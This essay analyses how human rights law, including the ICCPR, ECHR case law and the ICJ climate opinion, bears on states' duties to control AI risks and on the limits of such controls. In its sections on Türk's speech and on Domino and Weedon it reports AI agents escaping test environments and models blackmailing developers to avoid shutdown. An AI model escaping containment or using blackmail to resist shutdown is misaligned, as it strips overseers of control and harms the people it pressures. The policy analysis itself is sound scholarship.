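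Politicians also use the word "emergency" outside its legal sense. In a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Despite the headline, a senator cannot declare a national emergency; under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president does. Even a presidential declaration does not suspend ICCPR rights unless the government also meets the conditions of article 4. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency after 11 September 2001, but the United States did not derogate from the ICCPR. Sanders was asking Congress to pass an ordinary statute, which it can do without declaring an emergency.

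## The duty of states to protect life from foreseeable danger

A government can also violate human rights by doing too little. The right to life obliges states to protect people from some dangers they did not create, so a campaigner might argue that states must control AI. No court or treaty body has yet found a state in breach of this duty over AI. The closest precedents mostly concern physical hazards, and they depend heavily on how certain and how near the danger was.

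### "Reasonably foreseeable" threats under the ICCPR

Article 6 of the ICCPR requires the law to protect everyone's life. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets this as a duty to take measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. A state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. But the state only has to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on it.

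The general comment addresses dangers close to two that worry supporters of AI controls. Under paragraph 26, states are to prepare, when necessary, for disasters such as "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". Paragraph 66 requires them to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors such as terrorists. If a government knew that a model could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon and still let a company publish the model's weights, it would find that decision hard to reconcile with paragraph 66.

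The list does not include loss of control. In paragraph 65, the closest passage, the Committee says nobody should develop and deploy autonomous weapons until their use has been shown to comply with article 6. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapons, but it does not cover other technology. For a commercial AI system that might escape human control, a claimant would have to rely on the general phrase about foreseeable threats, and the Committee does not explain how likely a threat must be to count as foreseeable.

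The Committee has been cautious about distant dangers. In *Daniel Billy and Others v. Australia* (2022), people from the Torres Strait Islands complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas, which they expected to make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee found violations of their rights to family life and to their culture, but not of their right to life. It thought Australia still had time to protect or relocate them, and Australia was already building sea walls. Several members disagreed. A government told that dangerous AI was ten years away could also argue that it still had time to act, but it would need to be taking comparable protective measures already.

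### Known dangers: *Osman* and *Öneryıldız*

The European Court of Human Rights' starting point is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). In March 1988 a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The police had known for about a year that something was wrong, and the family's home and car had been repeatedly vandalised. The Court held that a state breaches article 2 of the ECHR if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost on this point by seventeen votes to three, because the majority could not find a moment at which the police should have realised that lives were in danger.

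The *Osman* test suits a threat from one person to another but fits risks from AI poorly, since the victims of an AI-aided epidemic could be anybody.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is a better match. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the waste buried houses in the slum below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. An expert report had warned of such an explosion two years earlier, but the authorities had not installed a gas-extraction system, though one would have been fairly cheap. The European Court unanimously found a violation of the right to life. It was enough that the authorities knew the tip was dangerous and that people lived next to it, even if they did not know when the gas would explode or whom it would kill.

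The Court also held that states must have rules for dangerous industrial activities that cover licensing, operation, safety and supervision, and it stressed the public's right to information about the danger. A government's own evaluators might report that a widely used model gives real help with a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. If the government did nothing for two years and somebody then used the model in an attack, it would have serious difficulty defending its inaction under *Öneryıldız*.

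### Remote dangers: the Swiss nuclear cases

In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station complained that they could not go to court to challenge the government's decision on its new operating licence. The case concerned the right to a hearing, not the right to life, but the European Court first had to decide whether the danger was close enough to affect the residents' rights. By twelve votes to eight, it held that they had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. A dissenting opinion questioned whether this meant that residents had to be exposed to radiation before they could go to court.

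The Court took the same approach to another Swiss power station in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), by twelve votes to five. It thought the link between the licence and the residents' rights was too remote, and that their real objection was to nuclear power in general. It left the question of how to regulate nuclear power to each country's democratic process.

A person who asked a European court to stop a training run because it might cause human extinction would probably get a similar answer. They would face the same danger as everyone else, and their objection would really be to advanced AI in general. The nuclear cases make it hard for an individual to enforce a state's duty before an accident, but they do not mean that the state has no duty.

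### Precaution in *Tătar*, *KlimaSeniorinnen* and *Cannavacciuolo*

The Court has since become more willing to act on uncertain evidence. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a gold mine in Baia Mare that used cyanide, where a dam broke in January 2000 and released roughly 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water. Vasile Tătar, who lived nearby, believed the pollution had worsened his son's asthma. The Court found too little evidence of that but still found a violation of the right to private life in article 8, because Romania had failed to assess the risks properly before and after the accident. It relied on the precautionary principle in a form that calls for effective and proportionate measures, so a government can't cite precaution to avoid the proportionality test.

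In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women and four individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposed the women to deadly heatwaves. The association won by sixteen votes to one, again under article 8. Switzerland had missed its earlier target for cutting emissions and had not worked out how much carbon it could still emit. The Court said that a "real and imminent" risk to life in this setting means a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is reasonably close to the applicant in substance and in time. It dismissed the individual women's complaints because none of them had shown that she was affected severely enough, but it let the association sue because of special features of climate change.

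In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights applied the right to life to pollution. The case concerned the "Land of Fires", an area around Naples and Caserta where criminal groups and businesses had buried, dumped and burned hazardous waste for decades. About 2.9 million people live there. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1996 a parliamentary commission found that there was no plan for supervision or cleanup. The next year an informer told another commission that waste was being buried systematically, and the state kept his evidence secret until 2013.

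Italy argued that nobody had proved the waste caused the applicants' illnesses. The Court replied that the state had a duty to protect them even if the precise effects on a particular person were uncertain. The applicants did not have to prove a direct causal link between the pollution and a specific disease or death (Strasbourg Observers). In the Court's view, the duty had existed since the 1990s, before the evidence of harm was well established (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The judgment was the first in which the Court found a violation of the right to life over large-scale pollution (ECHR Blog, *A Landmark Judgment*, 2025).

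The Court has not always followed this approach. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, a May 2025 judgment about long-term industrial pollution in Salerno, it again applied the precautionary principle and found a violation of article 8, the right to private life, but refused to consider the complaint under the right to life. Radina (2025) criticises the judgment in *Is Article 8 Enough?*. Precaution therefore has firmer support under the right to private life than under the right to life.

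### What could replace climate science for AI

In the pollution and climate cases that applicants won, the hazard already existed. Cyanide was stored behind a dam, toxic waste was in the ground and greenhouse gases were warming the planet. The uncertainty was about how much harm each hazard would do, and to whom. With loss of control over AI, experts disagree about whether the hazard will ever exist. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states must act because the risk of extinction is not zero, but this difference makes their argument difficult to base on these judgments. Even in *Osman*, which concerned an ordinary murder, the European Court of Human Rights held that "not every claimed risk to life" obliges the authorities to act.

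The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges also had authoritative scientific reports and agreed targets, both of which a court would lack in a case about AI. Governments approve the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and few scientists dispute their substance. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states had agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and Switzerland had set emission targets in its own law, so the judges did not have to decide for themselves what level of carbon dioxide was safe.

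The UN has recently set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could in time report a scientific consensus on AI risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did on emissions. That depends on experts agreeing, which is more likely on testable questions about weapons than on the probability of extinction.

States are further from agreeing on targets for AI than for emissions. Emissions add up across countries, so a court can ask whether one country is exceeding its share. Computing power also adds up, but limiting each country's share would not be enough, because a single secret project could cause a catastrophe even if every other country complied. A better target would be a list of things that no AI system may be allowed to do, with an agreed test for each. Until states agree on such a list, a court could hold a government to its own rules. If a country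 required developers to stop when a model failed a safety test, and then ignored the failures, a court could measure its conduct against that requirement, much as the European Court of Human Rights measured Switzerland against its emission targets.

The table shows what the duty probably requires on present evidence. All of it is reasoning by analogy.

| Danger | Evidence | What the state should probably do now | What the duty does not yet require |
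|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided biological attack | Repeatable tests of existing models | Have models tested before release; be able to stop an unsafe release | A ban on all advanced models |
| Large cyberattack | Real intrusions by AI agents | Prepare disaster plans; require incident reports; protect hospitals and power grids | A halt to AI research |
| Loss of control | Escapes from test environments; disputed forecasts | Investigate the risk; inspect leading laboratories; set containment rules | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

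Enforcing even the modest duties would be difficult. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court refused to let environmental associations use the standing rule from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because that rule applies only to climate change. A group campaigning against AI extinction would face the same obstacle, and the Swiss nuclear cases would count against its individual members. A hospital patient injured in a cyberattack would have a much better case, but could bring it only after the attack.

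### Voeneky's case for human rights law

Well before the current worries about AI, the legal scholar Silja Voeneky proposed binding human rights as a possible foundation for legitimate governance, at several levels, of risks from scientific and technical progress that could kill most or all people. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) thinks that governing these risks should be a priority for every state, because humans create them and are fully responsible if one leads to disaster. The debate about how to govern them had largely ignored human rights. The proposal would also answer scientists who claim that human society cannot decide what it wants, since states have already agreed on a list of rights.

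The treaties that oblige states to protect life also protect research, privacy and expression, so a government that relies on them to justify a control has to accept their limits too. This is an advantage of the proposal over treating extinction as a purely technical problem. Its weakness is that agreement on the rights does not settle how to rank them. Two governments could both accept the right to life and freedom of research and still disagree about whether to ban a training method.

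In *The future of human rights*, James Dawes doubts that human rights institutions could cope with such dangers. He attended the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow and describes how India and China got a pledge to phase out coal weakened at the last moment. Weeks later, Russia, the United States, India and Israel blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons. Governments took until November 2026 to agree to start work on rules for such weapons, which is slow by the standards of AI, and they left open whether the rules would be binding. Dawes still does not want to abandon existing institutions. He compares them to cloth masks in the pandemic, which saved lives although people still needed a vaccine. But his examples are failures of diplomacy, and a human rights court can rule against a government without the unanimous consent of governments, though it needs their cooperation to enforce the ruling.

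### Türk and the Joint Committee

UN officials have begun to apply the duty to AI directly. On 18 June 2026 OHCHR published a report on states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* says the report treats due diligence as an existing legal duty that applies once harm is foreseeable, so a state cannot plead ignorance of risks that scientists have already documented. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* adds that states must regulate private developers as well as their own use of AI, and should prohibit uses whose risks they cannot effectively reduce. But the uses that OHCHR singles out for precaution are in policing, border control, welfare and the military, so extending the duty to a laboratory that is training a more capable model requires further argument.

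Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared the concern of people in the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" (*HRC 63*, Türk, 2026). He said AI is too powerful if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He wanted countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, with independent verification, and promised to write to the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that both of his examples had already happened in some form, the escape in July and the blackmail in published tests of models. Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that his office was also worried about disruption to services, communications and democratic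 systems.

In the part of the speech about AI, Türk did not discuss proportionality, what should happen to a model that crossed a red line, or how much inspectors could see. These omissions do not imply approval of every control that works. Later in the same speech he condemned digital surveillance as a tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, and criticised what governments do in the name of national security. The speech is good evidence that the danger has become a human rights concern, but it does not bind any state.

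A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in the United Kingdom. Alton, who chaired the committee of MPs and peers for part of the inquiry, had quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warning about existential threats. In December 2025 the committee took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. But its report focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, with examples such as sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners.

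The committee was more explicit than Türk about proportionality. In the accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's current chair, Alex Sobel, calls for proportionate regulation that targets the greatest risks. The committee would set lighter duties for low-risk systems, require prior approval for some high-risk ones and prohibit uses that are incompatible with human rights. It also opposes "unjustified burdens on businesses". Regulators often use "proportionality" in this sense, to mean matching the strictness of a rule to the size of the risk. Under the human rights test, the rule's effects on people also count, such as those on a researcher who can't publish or a customer whose records an inspector reads.

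The committee found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, and that developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. Under *Öneryıldız*, the duty to protect life requires a legal framework for dangerous activities. If a court accepted that training or releasing the most capable models is such an activity, voluntary cooperation would probably not be enough.

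### The objection that catastrophe crowds out present harms

In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino of Harvard Law School and Jen Weedon of Columbia University complain that warnings of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies have dominated the discussion, while few people ask what AI is doing to people's rights now. They argue that companies and researchers choose which risks to name and measure, then present the result as an objective property of the models. In their view, the task of solving the problem then falls to companies and their technical experts, and accountability and remedies get less attention.

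Domino and Weedon use the escape of OpenAI's agents as an example. News reports described a "rogue" agent and out-of-control AI. An independent investigation found that several human decisions about the design of the experiment had contributed, but it treated governance as outside its scope. Domino and Weedon are right that this omission matters, and the European Court's cases support them. In *Öneryıldız*, which concerned a methane explosion, the judges asked who had known about the gas and what those people had done. A court considering an AI accident should ask the same about the managers who approved the experiment and the officials who supervised the company.

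The objection also has some legal force. Harms that are already happening are easier to foresee, so the duty to prevent them is clearer. A government that knew its police were using a biased face recognition system could not defend itself by pointing out that it had spent years preparing for the larger danger of superintelligence.

Having present dangers to deal with does not entitle states to ignore the larger one in the meantime. The Italian authorities no doubt had other urgent problems in the 1990s, and dealing with buried waste was easy to postpone because most of the harm came later. Many of the measures also overlap. A regulator with the power to test models, inspect companies and hear complaints could deal with both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. The conflict is more serious when a measure against one danger hinders work on the other, for example if a law against leaking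 dangerous information stopped outsiders from testing a model for racial bias.

### Why a duty to act does not justify every means

The duty to protect life obliges a government to take effective action, but it does not give the government new powers over other people. In *Osman*, the Court held that the police must control crime in a way that fully respects "due process and other guarantees". It refused to blame them for not arresting or searching the teacher when they reasonably believed they lacked sufficient grounds for suspicion.

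The Court was blunter in *Jendrowiak v. Germany* (2011). Germany had kept a sex offender in preventive detention beyond the ten-year maximum that applied when he committed his crimes, and argued that it had a duty to protect his potential victims. The Court accepted that Germany had this duty, but held that a state may not fulfil it by violating the offender's rights. A government therefore could not justify detaining an AI researcher without a lawful ground by citing its duty to protect humanity.

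The UN Human Rights Committee takes the same view in General Comment 36. States must criminalise violence that is likely to kill, but the penalties must be compatible with the whole ICCPR. States must also try to prevent suicides "without violating their other Covenant obligations". Both qualifications imply that the right to life does not override all other rights.

Courts reconcile the duty with its limits mainly by leaving the choice of measures to the state. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court gave Switzerland little discretion over whether to set targets for cutting emissions but a wide margin of appreciation in how to meet them, and it did not order specific measures such as a carbon tax or a ban on petrol cars. Even in *Cannavacciuolo*, where its instructions were unusually detailed, it required Italy to set up a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public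 information platform within two years. These measures restrict rights very little. If Italy had responded by closing every factory in the region, the owners could have challenged that decision separately.

The same two stages apply to AI controls. The duty can require the state to respond to a danger, and it strengthens the government's case on legitimate aim and in the final balancing. The control must still pass the ordinary tests, so the duty does not justify a ban if a reporting scheme and compulsory testing would deal with the danger.

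Each stage also requires a different strength of evidence. A court will want fairly strong evidence before it finds that a state violated the right to life by doing nothing, but a mild restriction can rest on weaker evidence. The evidence for many AI controls falls between these standards, so a legislature may adopt them but has no legal duty to do so. A requirement to file monthly reports on large training runs is probably one example.

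Lack of statutory power is a much weaker excuse for a state that fails to stop a dangerous release than for an individual police officer. The excuse can work for the officer because *Osman* requires only reasonable steps within the authorities' existing powers. The state, however, can pass a new law, and it has a duty under *Öneryıldız* to regulate dangerous activities before they kill people.

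## Threats and controls that cross borders

A government owes human rights only to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means the people on its territory. This rule fits AI badly because AI services and the harms they contribute to can cross borders. A cloud company in Frankfurt may rent chips to a biologist in Nairobi, and a model trained in one country could help someone start an epidemic in another. Whether a person abroad can complain depends on the treaty and on what the state did.

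### Jurisdiction over people abroad

Under article 1 of the ECHR, states must secure rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction". The European Court of Human Rights applies this beyond a state's borders mainly when the state controls foreign territory, as an occupying army does, or when its agents have power over a person abroad, for example by arresting them. Article 2 of the ICCPR covers individuals within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government takes the "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejects that reading. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, it repeated that the ICCPR also binds states when they exercise jurisdiction abroad.

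In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), two men, one in Florida and one in Berlin, suspected British intelligence of intercepting their messages. The tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance refused to investigate because they lived abroad. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for the men. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders without accountability* explains that the Court located the interference in Britain, where officials intercept, search, examine and use the messages. The Court compared this to searching someone's house while they are abroad.

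In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, six young people in Portugal complained that governments across Europe were exposing them to heatwaves and wildfires by failing to cut emissions. The European Court of Human Rights (2024) accepted that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind" and that emissions in one country harm people in others. But it held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants, and it dismissed their complaint against Portugal because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

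The applicants had argued that a state has jurisdiction over a person if it controls that person's interests protected by the ECHR. The Court required control over the person, reasoning that otherwise almost anyone harmed by climate change anywhere could sue any member state. It also held that the gravity of a danger cannot create jurisdiction, so even a credible threat of human extinction would not let people sue a foreign government in Strasbourg.

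The UN Human Rights Committee (2021) has a broader rule for the right to life. Under paragraph 63 of its General Comment 36, a state's duties cover people abroad whose right to life its activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), this arguably goes further than the usual test, because the state needs power only over someone's enjoyment of the right, not over the person. In paragraph 22, the Committee also expects each state to regulate corporate activities on its territory that have such an impact abroad.

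The UN Human Rights Committee has relied on paragraph 63 in deciding individual complaints. In *A.S. and Others v. Italy* (2020), passengers on a sinking boat in the Mediterranean phoned the rescue centre in Rome, which referred them to Malta. More than 200 people drowned. The boat was outside Italian waters, but the Committee found that Italy had jurisdiction and had violated the right to life. Several members dissented. The passengers depended on the officials who took their calls, so the case does not show that the Committee would accept a complaint about an AI laboratory from someone in another country who had no contact with the state's officials.

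### A customer, a researcher and a neighbour

Suppose a German agency searches a cloud company's usage records for signs of a dangerous training run, and one of the customers is the biologist in Nairobi. Under *Wieder*, the biologist could probably rely on the ECHR without ever having been to Europe, because the officials collect and read the records in Germany. The agency's complaints body would have to hear complaints from people who live abroad, which the British tribunal had refused to do. If the chip were in Nairobi and sent its reports to Germany, the collection would happen in Kenya but the examination would still happen in Germany. The reasoning in *Wieder* suggests that this would be enough for the ECHR to apply.

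The biologist could expect support from the UN Human Rights Committee under the ICCPR. In 2014 the Committee told the United States that its surveillance must respect people's privacy regardless of their nationality or location. The US government's reading of article 2 leads to the opposite conclusion.

A researcher whose country loses access to chips is in a much weaker position. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), a Syrian family had applied for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut to escape the war, and officials in Brussels refused. The European Court found that Belgium had no jurisdiction over them. Landmark Chambers' *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights hands down important judgment on extraterritoriality* reports that the effect of a national decision on people living abroad was not enough to establish jurisdiction. A researcher abroad who is denied chips has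 a less urgent claim than the family did and is unlikely to succeed where they failed.

The Committee's broader rule does not help the researcher either, because it covers the right to life, not expression. The economic and social covenant protects science and has no clause limiting it to a state's territory, but the International Court of Justice has described its rights as "essentially territorial". Someone inside the exporting country may have a better claim. A chip maker could bring a property claim under the ECHR. If the control covered model weights or technical papers as well as hardware, a co-author could rely on freedom of expression, which the ICCPR and the ECHR both protect "regardless of frontiers".

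A person endangered by another country's laboratory would probably fail at the European Court of Human Rights too, because that country does not control the people at risk. A dangerous model may come from a single building, which makes it easier to show who caused the harm than in *Duarte Agostinho*, where the Court observed that greenhouse gases cannot generally be traced to specific installations. But if the Court allowed such claims and the danger were extinction, everyone on Earth could sue, which is the result the Court wanted to avoid.

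The same person has a real argument under General Comment 36. It would be strongest if a government knew that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen and allowed its release anyway. The state could reply that the harm was not "direct", because a terrorist would have to misuse the model first. The Committee was cautious about such links in *Yassin and Others v. Canada* (2017), where Palestinian villagers complained about two Quebec-registered companies building homes in an Israeli settlement. It accepted that a state may have to prevent its companies from violating rights abroad, but dismissed the complaint because the villagers had not sufficiently shown how Canada's duties connected to the harm.

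The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a 2017 advisory opinion, reasoning that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad if it controls the activity that harms them. That test suits a laboratory whose work could harm people in other countries, but the European Court of Human Rights declined to adopt it in *Duarte Agostinho*.

These predictions all rest on analogy, since no court has ruled on any of the three situations.

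| Person abroad | ECHR | ICCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Customer whose cloud records officials read | Probably protected | Protected in the Committee's view, but not in the US government's |
| Researcher who loses access to chips | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Person endangered by a foreign laboratory | Probably not protected | Possibly protected, if the threat to life is direct and reasonably foreseeable |

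### Export controls and chip tracing

Export controls affect many people who cannot challenge them. The Global Network Initiative accepts that these controls often have a legal basis and that national security is often a legitimate aim for them. It suggests that governments assessing proportionality may need to count the computing power and scientific capacity lost by people unconnected with the threat, as well as losses to their own citizens. A targeted country may retaliate with its own controls, which can hold back science in the country that acted first.

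A rule that the US government published in January 2025 would have capped sales of AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland and Portugal, although a major worry was that chips would end up in China. Eighteen close allies would have had no national limit. Orders below about 1,700 advanced chips would not have counted towards the caps, so a university that wanted a few dozen would have been largely unaffected. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. An exemption for small orders can protect researchers without weakening the control much, though smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

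The Global Network Initiative considers these concerns generally smaller when a control directly serves human rights, for example by limiting surveillance. Such a purpose strengthens the government's case in the final balancing, but it does not reduce the harm to a student who loses access to a computer. The group also warns that rules aimed at particular countries can stigmatise their workers and companies and discourage research partnerships. A licence that depended on the buyer's record and intended use would treat people more fairly, but officials would find it harder to check.

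Tracing chips after a sale may be a milder alternative to refusing the sale. An exporting government might let a Kenyan university buy chips if it could confirm that they stayed there. The Global Network Initiative fears that tracing threatens privacy, but the risk depends on the device. Tracing a chip in a portable computer reveals its owner's movements, while the location of a large data centre reveals nothing personal. A government could limit the privacy risk by excluding consumer devices and checking only which country a chip is in.

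The European cases on jurisdiction give a government that mainly wants to avoid litigation a reason to ban the sale of the chips rather than trace them. If a European agency traced the chips, the scientists using them might be able to challenge the tracing under *Wieder*. They would probably have no claim if the agency banned the sale, although the ban would hurt them more.

### Developers who can move abroad

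A developer facing a strict national rule can move its work to another country. Developers that stay can then argue that the rule is unsuitable because the danger continues elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights gave some weight to a similar argument in *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992). Irish courts had banned two counselling agencies from telling pregnant women about abortion clinics in Britain. The Court found a violation of free expression, partly because the ban was absolute. It also observed that women could find the information in magazines and telephone directories, and that many still travelled to Britain for abortions.

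Moving a large training run abroad is hard, since the developer needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and staff willing to relocate. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them to a foreign server within hours, so a national ban on publishing weights may achieve little once a copy has left the country.

A simple formula shows what a government needs to know before it acts alone:

reduction in world risk = s × (1 − m × d)

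Here s is the share of the world's AI risk that arises in the country, m is the fraction of the risky work that moves abroad instead of stopping, and d is how many times as dangerous that work is after the move. Suppose the country accounts for 60% of the risk. If a quarter of the work moves to places that are just as safe, the control still removes 45% of the world's risk. If half of it moves to places where poor supervision doubles the danger, the control leaves the world's risk unchanged, and if more than half moves there, the risk increases.

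Nobody can measure precisely how many developers would leave because of a ban or how much more dangerous they would become, but a government defending one should at least be able to say where they would go and what rules apply there. A reporting duty needs less evidence of this kind, because few companies would leave a country to avoid reporting. The risk of relocation is therefore a reason for a country acting alone to start with lighter controls, but a weak reason to have none unless most developers would leave and become more dangerous.

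A treaty would help by leaving developers fewer countries to move to. But if courts rejected every national control until other countries had adopted one, it would be very hard for any country to go first. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights stressed that each state has its own share of responsibility for climate change, whatever other states do. That supports acting first, but it concerns a state's duties and does not excuse a restriction that achieves nothing. One compromise would be to pass a ban that takes effect only when certain other countries adopt an equivalent, and to require reporting and testing in the meantime. This would give developers fair warning and other governments more reason to join.

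### The duty to prevent harm in other countries

States also owe duties to one another. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in the United States caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice traced the duty to prevent significant environmental harm back to that case, and held that the duty covers the global climate as well as pollution that crosses a single border. The opinion is not binding, but the duty is part of customary law, which binds states even if they have joined no climate treaty.

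The duty requires a state to make serious efforts, but not to succeed. How much it must do depends on the combined probability and severity of the harm, a standard closer to expected value than anything in the necessity test. Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring "plausible indications of potential risks". The state must look for the evidence it lacks, assess risky projects before they start and, where appropriate, notify and consult other countries. States with greater resources must do more.

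If the duty covered AI, a government would have to consider people abroad before it allowed a company to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen. It would assess the risk and warn other governments early enough for them to prepare. The duty could also include stopping the release if the evidence were strong.

But this duty concerns the environment. The International Court of Justice has said the environment includes "the very health of human beings", so the duty might cover an engineered epidemic, but it would not cover an attack on foreign banks. *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged two British warships, fits a cyberattack better. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that knew AI agents in one of its data centres were attacking foreign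 hospitals would have trouble defending its inaction. The principle helps less with an accident that nobody foresaw.

Weaker evidence would also make the duty less demanding for AI. The Court set a strict standard for climate change because it considered the risk "indisputably established". The risk of losing control of AI is still disputed, so the duty is more likely to require investigation and warnings than a ban.

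In the same opinion, the Court recognises a duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. States need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. By analogy, a government that regarded AI as a threat to humanity should at least try to negotiate. The Court also says that states must take human rights into account when carrying out their environmental obligations, so a duty to protect foreigners would not exempt an AI control from the ordinary tests.

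### Who answers for an international inspectorate

A treaty might assign inspections to an international body, which would not be a party to the ICCPR or the ECHR. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court refused to hear a complaint about a boy killed in Kosovo by a cluster bomb that international forces had failed to clear. It attributed the failure to the United Nations and not to France, which led the troops in the area. If an inspector employed by a treaty body copied the private messages of an AI laboratory's staff, the staff might have nobody to sue.

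States have less protection when their own officials carry out an international decision. *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) arose after the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze and hand over assets belonging to senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government. A sanctions committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi and a company he managed. The Council believed he had run the finances of the Iraqi secret services. Switzerland moved to confiscate the assets of both. The Swiss courts checked that both names were on the list but would not consider whether they belonged there.

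The European Court held by fifteen votes to two that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing. The Security Council had not expressly prohibited courts from reviewing the listings, so Switzerland should have given Al-Dulimi and the company a real opportunity to show that theirs were arbitrary. Switzerland did not have to re-examine the Security Council's reasons in full.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have a technical body decide which research to prohibit. Suppose a European country joined such a treaty and closed a company because the body had classified its work as prohibited. Under *Al-Dulimi*, a national court should be able to hear the company's evidence and check whether the classification was arbitrary. The company would have a stronger case than Al-Dulimi did, because obligations under the UN Charter take priority over other treaties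 and those under an ordinary AI treaty would not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model for inspections. When another member demands a surprise inspection, the inspected state must give as much access as it can, but may take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. In the United States, officials need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. An AI treaty could similarly require approval from a national judge and have national officials accompany the inspectors, so the state would remain responsible for the search. The judge would have to be available within hours, or a developer could use the delay to delete evidence.

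One of that convention's safeguards would not work for AI. During a surprise inspection, the host may protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computer systems, but AI inspectors would need to examine that equipment and those systems. A better rule would let inspectors measure how much computation a machine had done and require separate approval before they read any files.

The treaty body would also need its own complaints procedure, since its inspectors could leak a company's model weights or wrongly accuse a scientist. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 after courts objected that people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list had no fair way to challenge their listing. But the ombudsperson only makes recommendations, which the Council can reject. A panel that could order a record corrected and award compensation would protect people better, though powerful governments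 might resist it.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have great influence over advanced AI, but human rights bodies have little power over either. Neither is subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 with several reservations. None of them removes the protection of privacy or expression, but people cannot enforce the treaty's main articles directly in US courts or complain to the Human Rights Committee. The US government has accepted a procedure that lets other states complain if they have accepted it too, but no state is known to have used it. That leaves the Committee's periodic review, which last covered the United States in October 2023.

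China signed the ICCPR in October 1998 but has not ratified it, so its only duty under the treaty is to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The ICCPR does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, which were under British and Portuguese rule when it was extended to them. The United States has ratified the ICCPR but not the economic and social covenant, which it signed in 1977 and China ratified in 2001. Neither country accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a country harmed by one of their laboratories would usually need that government's consent or a specific treaty clause to bring a case against it there.

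The same AI ban would therefore face very different scrutiny in different places. An American developer could rely on the US Constitution, but a foreign customer might struggle to do so. In mainland China, neither a developer nor a customer would have an international court or committee to turn to.

An AI treaty that included both countries could fill part of this gap by setting its own rules on judicial approval, deletion of inspectors' records and appeals. The two governments would have a practical reason to agree to some of these rules, since each would want to protect its companies from inspectors who might be working for the other. They would have less reason to protect a scientist's freedom to publish or a customer's privacy, so other countries would probably have to insist on those protections.
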